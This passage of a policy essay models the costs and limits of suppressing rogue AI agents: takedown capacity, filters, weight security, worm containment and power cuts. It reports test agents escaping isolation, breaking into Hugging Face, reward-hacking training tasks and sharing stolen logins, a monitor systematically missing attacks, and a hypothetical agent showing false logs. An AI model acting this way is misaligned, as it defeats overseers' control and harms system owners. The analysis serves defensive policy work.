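The record of ordinary takedowns is most useful for agents that criminals run, because an operator who loses an agent faces much the same choice as the owner of a seized booter. About half of the booters came back in the first wave, which happens to match the replacement rate in the earlier invented example, where it cut the effective removal rate from 12 to 6. In the second wave all of them came back, so the seizures gained little more than two days of downtime. The record is less useful for agents that nobody runs, because the owners who did quit were people who could worry about prison, and these agents have no such owner.

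A self-sufficient agent has no controller to seize, because the model that directs it runs on the same machine. Planting false entries in its list of other copies would keep the copies from working together, but wouldn't stop any of them. Losing contact could still slow them down, since the agents in Anthropic's October 2026 test did much better with notes from earlier generations.

Many agents would be less self-sufficient. Some copies of Guan and colleagues' worm, for example, relied on a model running on another machine. A machine that serves several copies works much like a botnet's controller, and shutting it down would disable every copy that had no other model to use.

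An agent may be easier to find than ordinary malware because it needs more memory and processing power. Mozi fits on a home router, whereas the largest model that Air and colleagues copied is a 119 GB file, which is hard to hide on a disk and would take more than two and a half hours to transfer over a 100-megabit connection. A company also has good reason to investigate if its expensive processors are suddenly busy with someone else's work.

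This advantage is smaller when the agent pays for its own server, since heavy use is normal there. It would largely disappear if small models became capable enough to run on household devices, where Conficker and Mozi lasted for years.

Abandoned agents could be harder to wait out than Conficker in one respect. Conficker relied on a few fixed ways of spreading, so it declined as people updated or replaced their computers. An agent that can switch to a different attack, as Guan and colleagues' worm could, would lose fewer targets to each update.

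## What prevention costs and how long it lasts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described their preventive measures in some detail but gave the cost of very few. Much of the burden wouldn't appear in a budget, because it consists of slower research, refused requests and defenders who can't use the best tools. How long a measure keeps working matters as much as its price.

### Isolating tests

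After its test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its security, monitoring, training and incident response. It is restricting its research computers' outside connections to a short list of approved addresses. High-risk model code must run behind two separate layers of network controls, in virtual machines (simulated computers that keep it away from the real ones). OpenAI is also isolating or replacing shared services like the package server through which the agents escaped, and is building a tool that can stop every test of a given type at once.

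OpenAI's plan gives no budget for prevention. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the company accepted that prevention would slow its research. Searching OpenAI's logs after the incident used about $7 million of computing time. If better isolation cost $2 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, it would pay for itself by preventing one such search every three and a half years, even without counting the harm to outsiders.

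The incident shows that a narrow fix can fail within days. When OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July, it removed a login that its agents shared and blocked the flaws they had used. Within four days, one of the agents got past the network controls through a previously unknown flaw. This is a good argument for using several independent layers of protection. If three independent layers each fail 5% of the time, all three fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so a few might still get through. The odds would be much worse if a shared service offered a way around all three layers.

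### Training against misbehaviour

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour it wanted to prevent. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied the library and received the reward. Such cheating and probing became more common as training went on.

The ExploitGym test then gave agents a reason to look for shortcuts. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing impossible tasks would probably have been a simple preventive measure, but a test of a model's limits needs very hard tasks, which are difficult to tell apart from impossible ones.

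OpenAI now plans to include more examples of safe behaviour early in training, penalise misbehaviour more consistently, and set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. Its August report gives neither costs nor results for these changes. The report's best evidence is for a much cheaper measure, which is running models with the scaffold and standing instructions that customers get. In preliminary experiments, models that ran with both were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks.

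If that reduction had applied in July, about seven agents might have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven could still have done a lot of damage, since agents shared stolen logins with each other. A criminal who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the instructions.

Training needs constant upkeep because each new model learns from new tasks, some of which have new loopholes. OpenAI reports that it has closed the vast majority of the loopholes it has seen, but that it still misses some as the tasks get more complex.

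### Testing before release

Testing takes staff and computing time, and may delay a release. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic documented its tests of Mythos Preview in a 244-page report, though it wasn't putting the model on general sale. In June 2026 the company also promised American government testers earlier access to its models, staff to help them and a "significant compute allocation", but gave no figures.

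Tests before release don't find every weakness. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected security partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government intervened three days after the release because of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

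Testing can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent, as OpenAI's did in July. Spending more on such tests without isolating them better could increase how often rogue agents appear.

### Securing model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states prioritize protecting the weights of the most advanced models. It also recommends tracking advanced chips and encouraging AI companies to block misuse.

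The protection helps most while nobody else has an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a model that helps show how much time better security might gain. Attackers can get a capability by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries, training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, or waiting for a rival's release. If each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, the average wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. The baseline total for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of about 12.6 months.

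Suppose that theft contributes 0.2 to that total, a figure invented for illustration. Making theft impossible would reduce the total to 0.75 and lengthen the wait to 16 months. The developer would gain a little over three months, and would then have to protect its next model too.

### Misuse filters

AI companies also run smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. These filters need little computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that first applies a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while answering. Only suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier. On exchanges related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, this two-step filter used about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the classifier on everything, and it could be harder to defeat.

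Wrongful refusals are likely to cost more. The researchers set the filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. At that rate, a service receiving 10 million requests a day would refuse 10,000 of them. If each refusal wasted a dollar's worth of somebody's time (an invented figure), the cost would be $3.7 million a year. At a refusal rate of 5%, it would be $183 million a year, far more than the $8 million a year saved by halving arrivals in the first invented example.

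Refusal rates depend heavily on what people use the model for. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams, but it didn't say how many people worked on them.

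Fable 5 launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, so users got weaker answers rather than none. Two months later, a more precise filter reduced these switches by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for better filters would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Blocking biology questions probably did less harm overall than a delay would have, though that harm fell on biologists and patients.

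Some refusals add very little safety. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding more often. Anthropic had found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an interest in playing down the report, but if it is right, the filter disrupts programmers' work while keeping almost nothing from attackers.

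Users can't judge how much a filter hinders them if they don't know it is there. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for hiding Fable 5's restrictions on work to develop advanced language models. The company made the restrictions visible and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

### What restricting Mythos cost

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. This is an unusually clear figure for the cost of a preventive measure, although the credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their list price. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Even if they had used every credit by then, the credits would come to less than $10,000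 per flaw.

Access changed several times over the following months:

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5, and selected partners get Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Everyone loses Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but some early partners keep Mythos Preview |
| June 26 | Some American organisations are cleared to use Mythos 5 again |
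| July 1 | The public gets Fable 5 back |
| October 6 | Verified security professionals on paid plans can apply for three levels of access |

Defenders outside the programme probably lost the most. When Anthropic announced the programme, Willison pointed out the "bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners". Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. The 200 organisations in the programme were at most about 0.1% of that number.

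The June 12 suspension shows how a restriction can affect more people than intended. The government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, but the company couldn't check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off everyone. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Reliable identity checks might have kept them available to Americans. The earlier estimate of what checks cost providers didn't include this benefit.

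Access during those weeks had little to do with who needed it most. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government cleared Mythos for some American companies on June 26. Anthropic gave no estimate of what the suspension cost its users.

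Restriction pays off only if the chosen defenders act before attackers catch up. In Commey's model, defenders install protection at a rate *μ* per year, attackers get an equivalent model at a rate *λ*, and the developer releases the model to everyone after *τ* years. The chance that the defenders finish first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline *λ* of 0.95 and a six-month head start, defenders who take six months on average have a 52% chance of finishing in time. Extending the head start to a year raises this to 64%, and cutting the average time to one month instead raises it to 93%. If both cost the same, helping defenders work faster would therefore be better than making everyone else wait longer. The formula covers only defenders with early access, so it leaves out the harm to everyone else.

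### Safer software at the target

Fixing software vulnerabilities protects against both agents run by criminals and agents that nobody controls, whichever model the agents use. Halving the share of vulnerable machines would also halve *g* for an agent that spreads by breaking into them.

According to Anthropic, the bottleneck is now checking flaws, telling the people responsible and getting repairs installed, rather than finding the flaws. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs and to check new code before release, but people still have to review the results. Anthropic's $4 million in donations comes to $400 for each of the 10,000 flaws, which would pay for less than seven hours of work at $60 an hour. Large companies can pay to fix their own code, but volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't.

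A repair lasts longer than a filter because it keeps working on every machine that receives it. Its overall effect still fades as programmers write new code with new flaws. Owners also have to install the repair, and Conficker survived for years on machines whose owners hadn't. Publishing a repair can also help attackers find the flaw in unrepaired machines.

### Why prevention needs upkeep

All of these measures lose some of their effect over time, partly because attackers adapt. OpenAI warns that ordinary changes to a network can also open gaps by accident, so it plans to have AI agents test its defences continually.

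Fading changes what prevention is worth. If a measure saves *s* dollars in its first year, loses a share *w* of its remaining effect each year, and the discount rate is *d*, then

present value = *s* / (*d* + *w*)

In the first invented example, halving arrivals saved $8 million a year, worth $160 million at a discount rate of 5%. If the effect faded by 30% a year, it would be worth only $23 million. Spending $3 million a year on upkeep to stop the fading would raise the value to $100 million, before subtracting the upfront cost. That upkeep would be worth paying for at up to about $6.9 million a year.

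Prevention therefore also costs money every year, and a comparison that treats it as a single payment understates its cost. The upkeep can still be good value, because its cost rises more with the number of models and systems to protect than with the number of rogue agents.

### When controls become too expensive

Controls on a dangerous capability also weaken because the capability gets cheaper to reproduce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced systems and controlling a fixed level of ability. Only a few organisations can afford the computing clusters that train the most advanced systems. But if the aim is to stop people from using AI to hack a power grid, controls have to cover everyone who can obtain a system capable of it, and that group grows over time. She writes that a task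 that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few large facilities and end up watching anyone with enough land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

In Sytsma's RAND model, falling costs lead more people to seek a capability. The authorities are willing to let only some of these people have it, so they have to keep it from a growing number of others. Controls fail when this costs more than the authorities can sustain.

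Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations want a capability at first, and that this number doubles every year as the capability gets cheaper. The authorities allow 20 organisations to have it. Keeping it from each of the others costs $1 million a year, and the authorities can spend $500 million a year. They reach that limit when 520 organisations want the capability, after about 5.7 years. If the number grew fourfold each year, they would reach it in less than three years.

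Doubling the budget would gain about one more year, and so would an export control that halved the number of organisations that wanted the capability. Such controls deter only organisations that consider the capability barely worth its price. A spy agency willing to pay ten times the price would still pursue it if the price doubled.

A budget lasts longer if enforcement costs grow slowly. If enforcement cost $10 million times the square root of the number of agents held back, the same $500 million would last about eight years, and doubling the budget would add about two more. The cost of a shared blocklist or an automatic check at a few large providers might grow this slowly, but the cost of investigating suspects one by one would not.

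Sytsma finds that controls fail only when several conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence most of them. In the invented example, controls fail because the capability keeps getting cheaper, demand grows far beyond what the authorities will allow, and enforcement costs, which rise with demand, outgrow the budget. A government can do little about the falling cost of the capability, but it can slow the growth in demand and choose cheaper ways to enforce the rules.

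American controls on chip exports are a discouraging precedent. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that three years of tightening did not produce a lasting American lead in AI and that the gap with China narrowed. It suggests the controls may even have helped China catch up faster, but this is hard to establish because nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with unlimited chips.

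### Using the time that controls gain

Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to train the people who run power grids, build new AI models into defensive software and plan for recovery after an attack. She supports modest delays to lengthen the buffer and better forecasts so that people can start preparing earlier.

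Sytsma would focus prevention on the things needed to turn a capability into harm, because they may stay scarce after the models have spread. For a biological weapon, these might include synthetic DNA. For rogue agents, they could include powerful rented processors, ways of turning stolen money into cash, and computers with unpatched flaws. Defenders can deny agents these things without having to control who has the model.

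The buffer may be too short. Anthropic forecast that other companies would have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months, but hospitals and water systems can take years to repair their software. Toner accepts that damage could be huge if AI advances very quickly or the defences prove hard to build. Restriction could still be worthwhile in that case, but it would postpone much of the damage rather than prevent it.

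### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights rules out many of the measures above, because the developer can no longer recall the model or make users keep its filters. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that criminals are adopting AI rapidly and urges Britain to clarify how police powers apply to open models before criminal use becomes routine.

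Many users already choose models without safeguards. SecureWorld reports that the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers describe as free of guardrails, and that these were downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and one person can download a model many times, so the download count is a poor guide to how many criminals use them.

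But defenders rely on open models too. After commercial models refused to analyse the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which also kept stolen passwords and the attackers' data inside the company. Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that no leading developer offered investigators a verified way around its filters. That may be too strong, since Anthropic already had a verification programme, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Kelley recommends keeping a tested open model ready as a backup.

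Commey's model explains why the two sides disagree. Restricting an AI model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. With Commey's baseline rates, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of getting a similar model within a year even if the developer restricts access to its own, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders. Publishing the weights raises both to 100%, so defenders gain more than these attackers. But opportunistic criminals may have almost no other source, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of the release.

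The best policy for releasing a model depends on which group of attackers matters most. Commey compares full restriction, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The case for openness is fairly strong when the concern is spying by well-funded states. It is weaker for scams and other common crimes, because restriction causes the longest delays for the people most likely to commit them.

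A country that restricts its own open models may achieve little if other countries don't restrict theirs. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. American restrictions would leave those models available to both criminals and defenders.

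### Whether to spend early or wait

Heavy spending on prevention now could address the wrong danger. *Radical Optionality* describes a view common among supporters of rapid innovation, who compare early AI rules to the rules that made nuclear power too expensive. In their view, regulators guarded against one risk and left people to die from air pollution that nuclear plants would have prevented. AI developers could make a similar mistake if, for example, they spent heavily on making models refuse to copy themselves and most of the harm came from scams.

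Waiting lets funders learn whether a danger is real before they pay to prevent it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme costs $100 million and has a 40% chance of targeting a real danger. If the danger is real, starting now prevents $300 million of harm, $50 million of it in the first year. Paying now therefore has an average net benefit of $20 million. If funders can find out within a year whether the danger is real, they can wait and pay only if it is. They would not prevent the first year's harm, but they would avoid paying for a useless programme, and the average net benefit would rise to $60 million, ignoring a year's interest.

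The calculation assumes that the programme would still work if it started a year later. But some failures can't be undone, such as the release of dangerous weights or copying that already outpaces removal. Suppose that, if the danger is real, waiting a year brings a small chance of a permanent $5 billion loss. If that chance is above 2%, paying now is better, even though the programme will probably prove unnecessary.

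Toner limits her argument in the same way. Societies have often adapted to criminals with new tools, so she is fairly willing to rely on adaptation to deal with AI misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work if people lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves, because societies have no experience with that.

Some spending is useful whichever danger proves real. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and other ways for governments to learn about advanced AI without holding it back much. Lawfare similarly urges the US government to hire more technical staff, after the government moved within weeks from voluntary sharing of new models to the June restrictions and back again. Software repairs and tools that can stop a runaway test are also broadly useful because they work against many kinds of agent, but a filter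 for a narrow kind of request loses most of its value if the forecast behind it is wrong.

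## Whether suppression can keep pace

In the model so far, defenders remove the same share of rogue agents however many are running. In a large outbreak that share must fall, because investigators and abuse desks can handle only a limited number of cases a year.

### A ceiling on takedowns

Let *K* be the enforcement capacity, the most takedowns that defenders can carry out in a year. With *N* agents running,

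change in *N* per year = *a* + *gN* − (*rN* or *K*, whichever is smaller)

In the first invented example, 100 agents arrive per year, each makes two copies per year, and defenders remove each one after a month on average (*r* = 12). Suppose *K* is 300. Normally ten agents run at once, and defenders need only 120 takedowns a year to keep the number there. At 25 agents, defenders are fully occupied, because 12 × 25 = 300. Beyond that, takedowns stay at 300 a year and the average agent lasts longer.

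The number can still fall from above 25, as long as the 300 takedowns exceed the 100 arrivals and the 2*N* new copies. This stops being true at

*N* = (*K* − *a*) / *g* = (300 − 100) / 2 = 100

Above 100 agents, the number grows without limit, even though nothing about the agents or the defenders has changed.

One sudden outbreak can push the number past this tipping point. Suppose that an agent finds a group of easy targets and quickly adds 80 agents to the usual ten. Defenders then remove agents only slightly faster than new ones appear, and need about a year to get back to normal. If the outbreak adds 100 agents instead of 80, they never do:

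| Time after the outbreak | Agents running (80 added) | Yearly bill | Agents running (100 added) | Yearly bill | Takedowns per year needed to stop growth (100 added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 90 | $125m | 110 | $145m | 320 |
| 6 months | 73 | $108m | 127 | $162m | 354 |
| 1 year | 26 | $61m | 174 | $209m | 448 |
| 2 years | 10 | $36m | 646 | $681m | about 1,400 |
| 3 years | 10 | $36m | 4,134 | $4.2bn | about 8,400 |

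Even the outbreak that defenders contain costs about $70 million in extra harm and takedowns, compared with $13 million if they had unlimited capacity. In the larger outbreak, they could stop the growth at the start with 7% more capacity. Two years later, they would need more than four times the capacity they have, so staff who can start immediately are worth far more than the same number hired later.

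The ceiling also changes which kind of prevention is most useful. In the original example, halving arrivals saved $8 million a year and halving the copying rate saved only $1.5 million. But halving arrivals raises the tipping point from 100 agents to 125, while halving the copying rate raises it to 200. Measures against copying can therefore protect better against runaway growth even if they save less in an ordinary year. Doubling *K* raises the tipping point further, to 250.

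A steady rise in arrivals can have the same result without any outbreak. At 200 arrivals a year, the stable level is 20 agents running at once, and the tipping point falls to 50. Above 250 arrivals a year, there is no stable level.

Real capacity is less rigid than in this model. Governments would hire people and borrow staff as the number of agents rose, and some takedowns remove many agents at once, for example by banning an account that hundreds of copies share. The model fits best when each agent needs its own investigation.

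### When more monitoring only adds work

Defenders can also use up their capacity without reducing harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses a game between a regulator and a firm that can profit from harmful conduct. When the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign what it does, and the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. Because penalties are limited, the game can settle into one of three patterns, in which the firm obeys the rules from the start, breaks them until the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

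Better monitoring can end the constant redesign, but only if the regulator's investment exceeds a certain threshold. Below it, the regulator catches more violations and has more work, but total harm may not fall.

The same thing could happen with a criminal's agent. Suppose the agent earns $1,000 a week, and after a takedown the criminal can spend $2,000 on a version that defenders don't recognise. This is worthwhile if the new version lasts more than two weeks. If defenders need eight weeks to find each version, they carry out 6.5 takedowns a year against this one criminal. If they need only four weeks, they carry out 13, which costs another $325,000 a year at $50,000 per takedown, and the criminal still has an agent running nearly all the time. The criminal gives up only when defenders can find each version in less than two weeks.

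AI can also make redesign cheaper, which raises the threshold. If a new version cost $500 instead of $2,000, defenders would have to find each one within three and a half days. There are signs that this is happening. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security analysts see hackers increasingly building new software for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

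Jin and colleagues considered a firm that the regulator can identify and fine. A criminal in an uncooperative country may lose only the agent, so the threshold for deterrence is probably higher for criminals than for firms.

False alarms matter as much as sensitivity when people have to review what an AI detector flags. If a team can check 3,000 alarms a year and one in ten is real, it can carry out at most 300 takedowns a year. If a more sensitive detector raises more alarms but only one in 20 is real, the team can still check only 3,000, so it can carry out at most 150 takedowns. In the example with 100 arrivals, this lowers the tipping point from 100 agents to 25.

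### How fast a worm must be blocked

The Code-Red worm of July 2001 infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Recovering from it and its later variants cost an estimated $2.6 billion. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used the record of the Code-Red outbreak to simulate how quickly defenders would have to react to a similar worm.

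The study compared two ways of containing a worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, while content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a recognisable piece of the worm. A method counted as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after a day in at least 95% of simulated outbreaks.

Defenders had to blacklist each infected computer within 20 minutes of its infection. Each one tried ten random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so it infected a new one about every 20 minutes. Content filtering could take two hours because one description of the worm was enough to block every copy. For a worm that searched 100 times as fast, even filtering had to start within about two minutes.

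These times assume that every computer on the internet takes part. Moore and colleagues also simulated filtering by only the 100 largest network operators, which covered 99.7% of the routes between vulnerable machines. Even when the operators reacted instantly, a worm that searched for targets ten times as fast as Code-Red still infected 18% of vulnerable machines within a day by spreading through the remaining 0.3% of routes.

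Containing a worm depended more on which networks filtered it than on how many did. With a two-hour reaction time, a Code-Red-like worm reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks filtered it, but less than 5% when the 40 largest operators did, because so much traffic passes through them. This suggests that a few large cloud and network companies could do more to contain rogue agents than thousands of small ones, provided the agents' traffic crosses the large companies' systems.

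Moore and colleagues studied containment because they thought prevention and repair would not be enough. They expected software flaws to persist, and most owners had taken 16 days to fix the one that Code-Red used. But they concluded that containment would also be hard, because it would have to be automatic, start within minutes and cover nearly all internet routes.

AI agents can make filtering harder. If an agent writes a different attack for each target, a filter has no fixed code to recognise, and filtering then works no better than blacklisting. But AI worms have so far spread much more slowly than Code-Red. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm took days to double, so people would have time to join the response if someone noticed it.

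### Attacks and repairs in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software that security testers had built to control AI agents with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the most prominent of these programs. It was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission.

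The attacks need little skill. CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, and ninety minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw. CrowdStrike was following dozens of groups that increasingly let AI decide how to attack.

Reports from Japan suggest how sharply the workload can increase. According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, roughly an eightfold rise in the daily rate. Over about half a year, breaches exposed some 260 million personal records, more than twice the country's population. Sim and Teo (2026), in *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*, report that the wave of breaches also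 hit South Korea.

In the example, defenders with a fixed capacity lose control if arrivals grow by a factor of only two and a half. But breach reports are a poor measure of arrivals, because one agent can attack many companies, many of the Japanese attacks may have involved people using AI for only part of the work, and companies may have become quicker to report. The NCSC didn't say how large its "marked rise" was.

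The agency also found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. Fast automated attacks also leave many traces for defenders to find.

Good practice mostly means installing patches before attackers exploit the flaws they fix. Surnow put the time from disclosure to exploitation in 2026 at 1.5 days. At that speed, a company that updates its software once a month leaves the average flaw open for about 13.5 days after attacks on it begin. Weekly updates would cut this to about two days and daily updates to zero, though attackers exploit some flaws sooner than average.

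Developers are fixing more software flaws. On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is consistent with the NCSC's later warning, since the attacks it described used weaknesses that were already known.

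Rapid patching can also disrupt systems. Johnson mentions that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have helped cause outages in the United States. A hospital that installs every patch on the day it is released may be safer from agents but more likely to break its own systems.

On December 1 the NCSC went further and told all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in AI had changed their risk. Two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in that network for the models to find. The NCSC advised companies to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

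### Whether defenders' AI can keep up

Defenders have AI too, and there is a reasonable case that it will help them more than it helps attackers. They can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them, and the repairs last. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, has compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that made it dangerous. On this view, the rise in attacks is partly a one-time result of decades of neglected software.

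Defenders may also have more computing power. They can legally run models in large data centres, while a rogue agent has to hijack or rent machines.

The case against relying on AI for defense is that the models make mistakes that people then have to find. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, draws this argument from the investigation of OpenAI's July incident. Three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, containing as much text as 10,000 novels. Some of the AI analysts they relied on adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One failed to identify the use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. Another suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was in fact the agents' own message board.

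This is weaker evidence than Albergotti suggests. The AI analysts were judging conduct after the event, which is harder than noticing that someone is using a stolen password. The human investigators, who had very little time, caught these errors.

Anthropic gave its monitor ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. A monitor with an even chance of catching an attack on each attempt would miss it ten times in a row only about once in 1,000. The failures were therefore systematic, and running the same monitor again would catch few of the missed attacks. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so those by ordinary criminals might be easier to catch.

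Even if defenders match every improvement attackers make, they can end up closer to the tipping point. Suppose AI doubles the rates at which agents arrive and copy themselves, and defenders also find and remove them twice as fast. Ten agents still run at once, but defenders now carry out 240 takedowns a year instead of 120, and with *K* still at 300, the tipping point falls from 100 agents to 25. Defenders would also have to double their capacity to be as safe as before. AI could double it if it also handled most of the complaints and clean-up, but the July incident required lawyers, outside specialists and rebuilt servers.

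The success of suppression also depends heavily on whether defenders or agents have the better tools. Agents that copy themselves benefit from any unprotected machine, wherever it is. Repairing a machine still protects the others a little, because more of the agents' attempts to spread fail.

### Laboratory copying compared with real detection

Laboratory tests of copying give an upper limit on how far an agent could spread before anyone noticed it. The following table uses growth rates from the earlier tests and examples to show how many agents would be running, starting from one, after three periods taken from real incidents: the two and a half days that OpenAI's agents spent in Hugging Face's systems, Mandiant's median of 14 days before intruders are detected, and the roughly three months before Anthropic found the earliest of its first three incidents.

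| Case | After 2.5 days | After 14 days | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues' worm | 3 | about 460 | more than the world's computers |
| TV boxes, doubling every three days | 2 | 25 | over a billion |
| Rented A100, a week's rent in advance | 1.1 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Hijacked servers, one in 1,000 suitable | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

At the speed of Palisade's chain of copies, there would be ten billion agents in about a day. This number is absurd, which is a good reason not to treat any of the faster cases as a forecast. The tests behind those cases gave the agents easy, undefended targets.

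A fast-spreading agent would probably also be easier to notice than the intruders in Mandiant's figures, many of whom try hard to avoid detection. But finding one copy doesn't remove the others. If defenders discover a worm after two weeks and it has reached 460 machines, they have to investigate each machine separately, unless the copies share an account, a model server or some other weak point.

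In the two slower cases, the agents would barely have begun to spread by then. The danger in the capacity model comes from an agent that spreads quickly through easy targets and then continues slowly. A worm as fast as Guan and colleagues' would reach 100 machines in only about ten days. Even if its copying rate then fell to two a year, defenders with a capacity of 300 takedowns could no longer keep up.

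### Cutting the power

If takedowns can't keep up, authorities could try to shut down whole data centres. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly enough.

Cutting the power can be treated as the last of six steps for suppressing a rogue agent. The first five are monitoring, revoking the agent's credentials, shutting down the model, asking the data centre's operator to shut down the facility, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. Any of these can fail. For example, the agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or its copies may run where the developer has no control.

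Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous agent on machines that people can identify. In their illustration, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking, and the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The agent shows the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing. The model's developer can't switch the agent off because it doesn't control the firm's machines.

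If companies refuse to act, the most realistic way to stop such an agent is a court order, which takes time. Cutting the facility off from the grid may not help, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one, so the agent could be running in many smaller places that officials don't know about. Colgan and colleagues accept that the plan would probably fail against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

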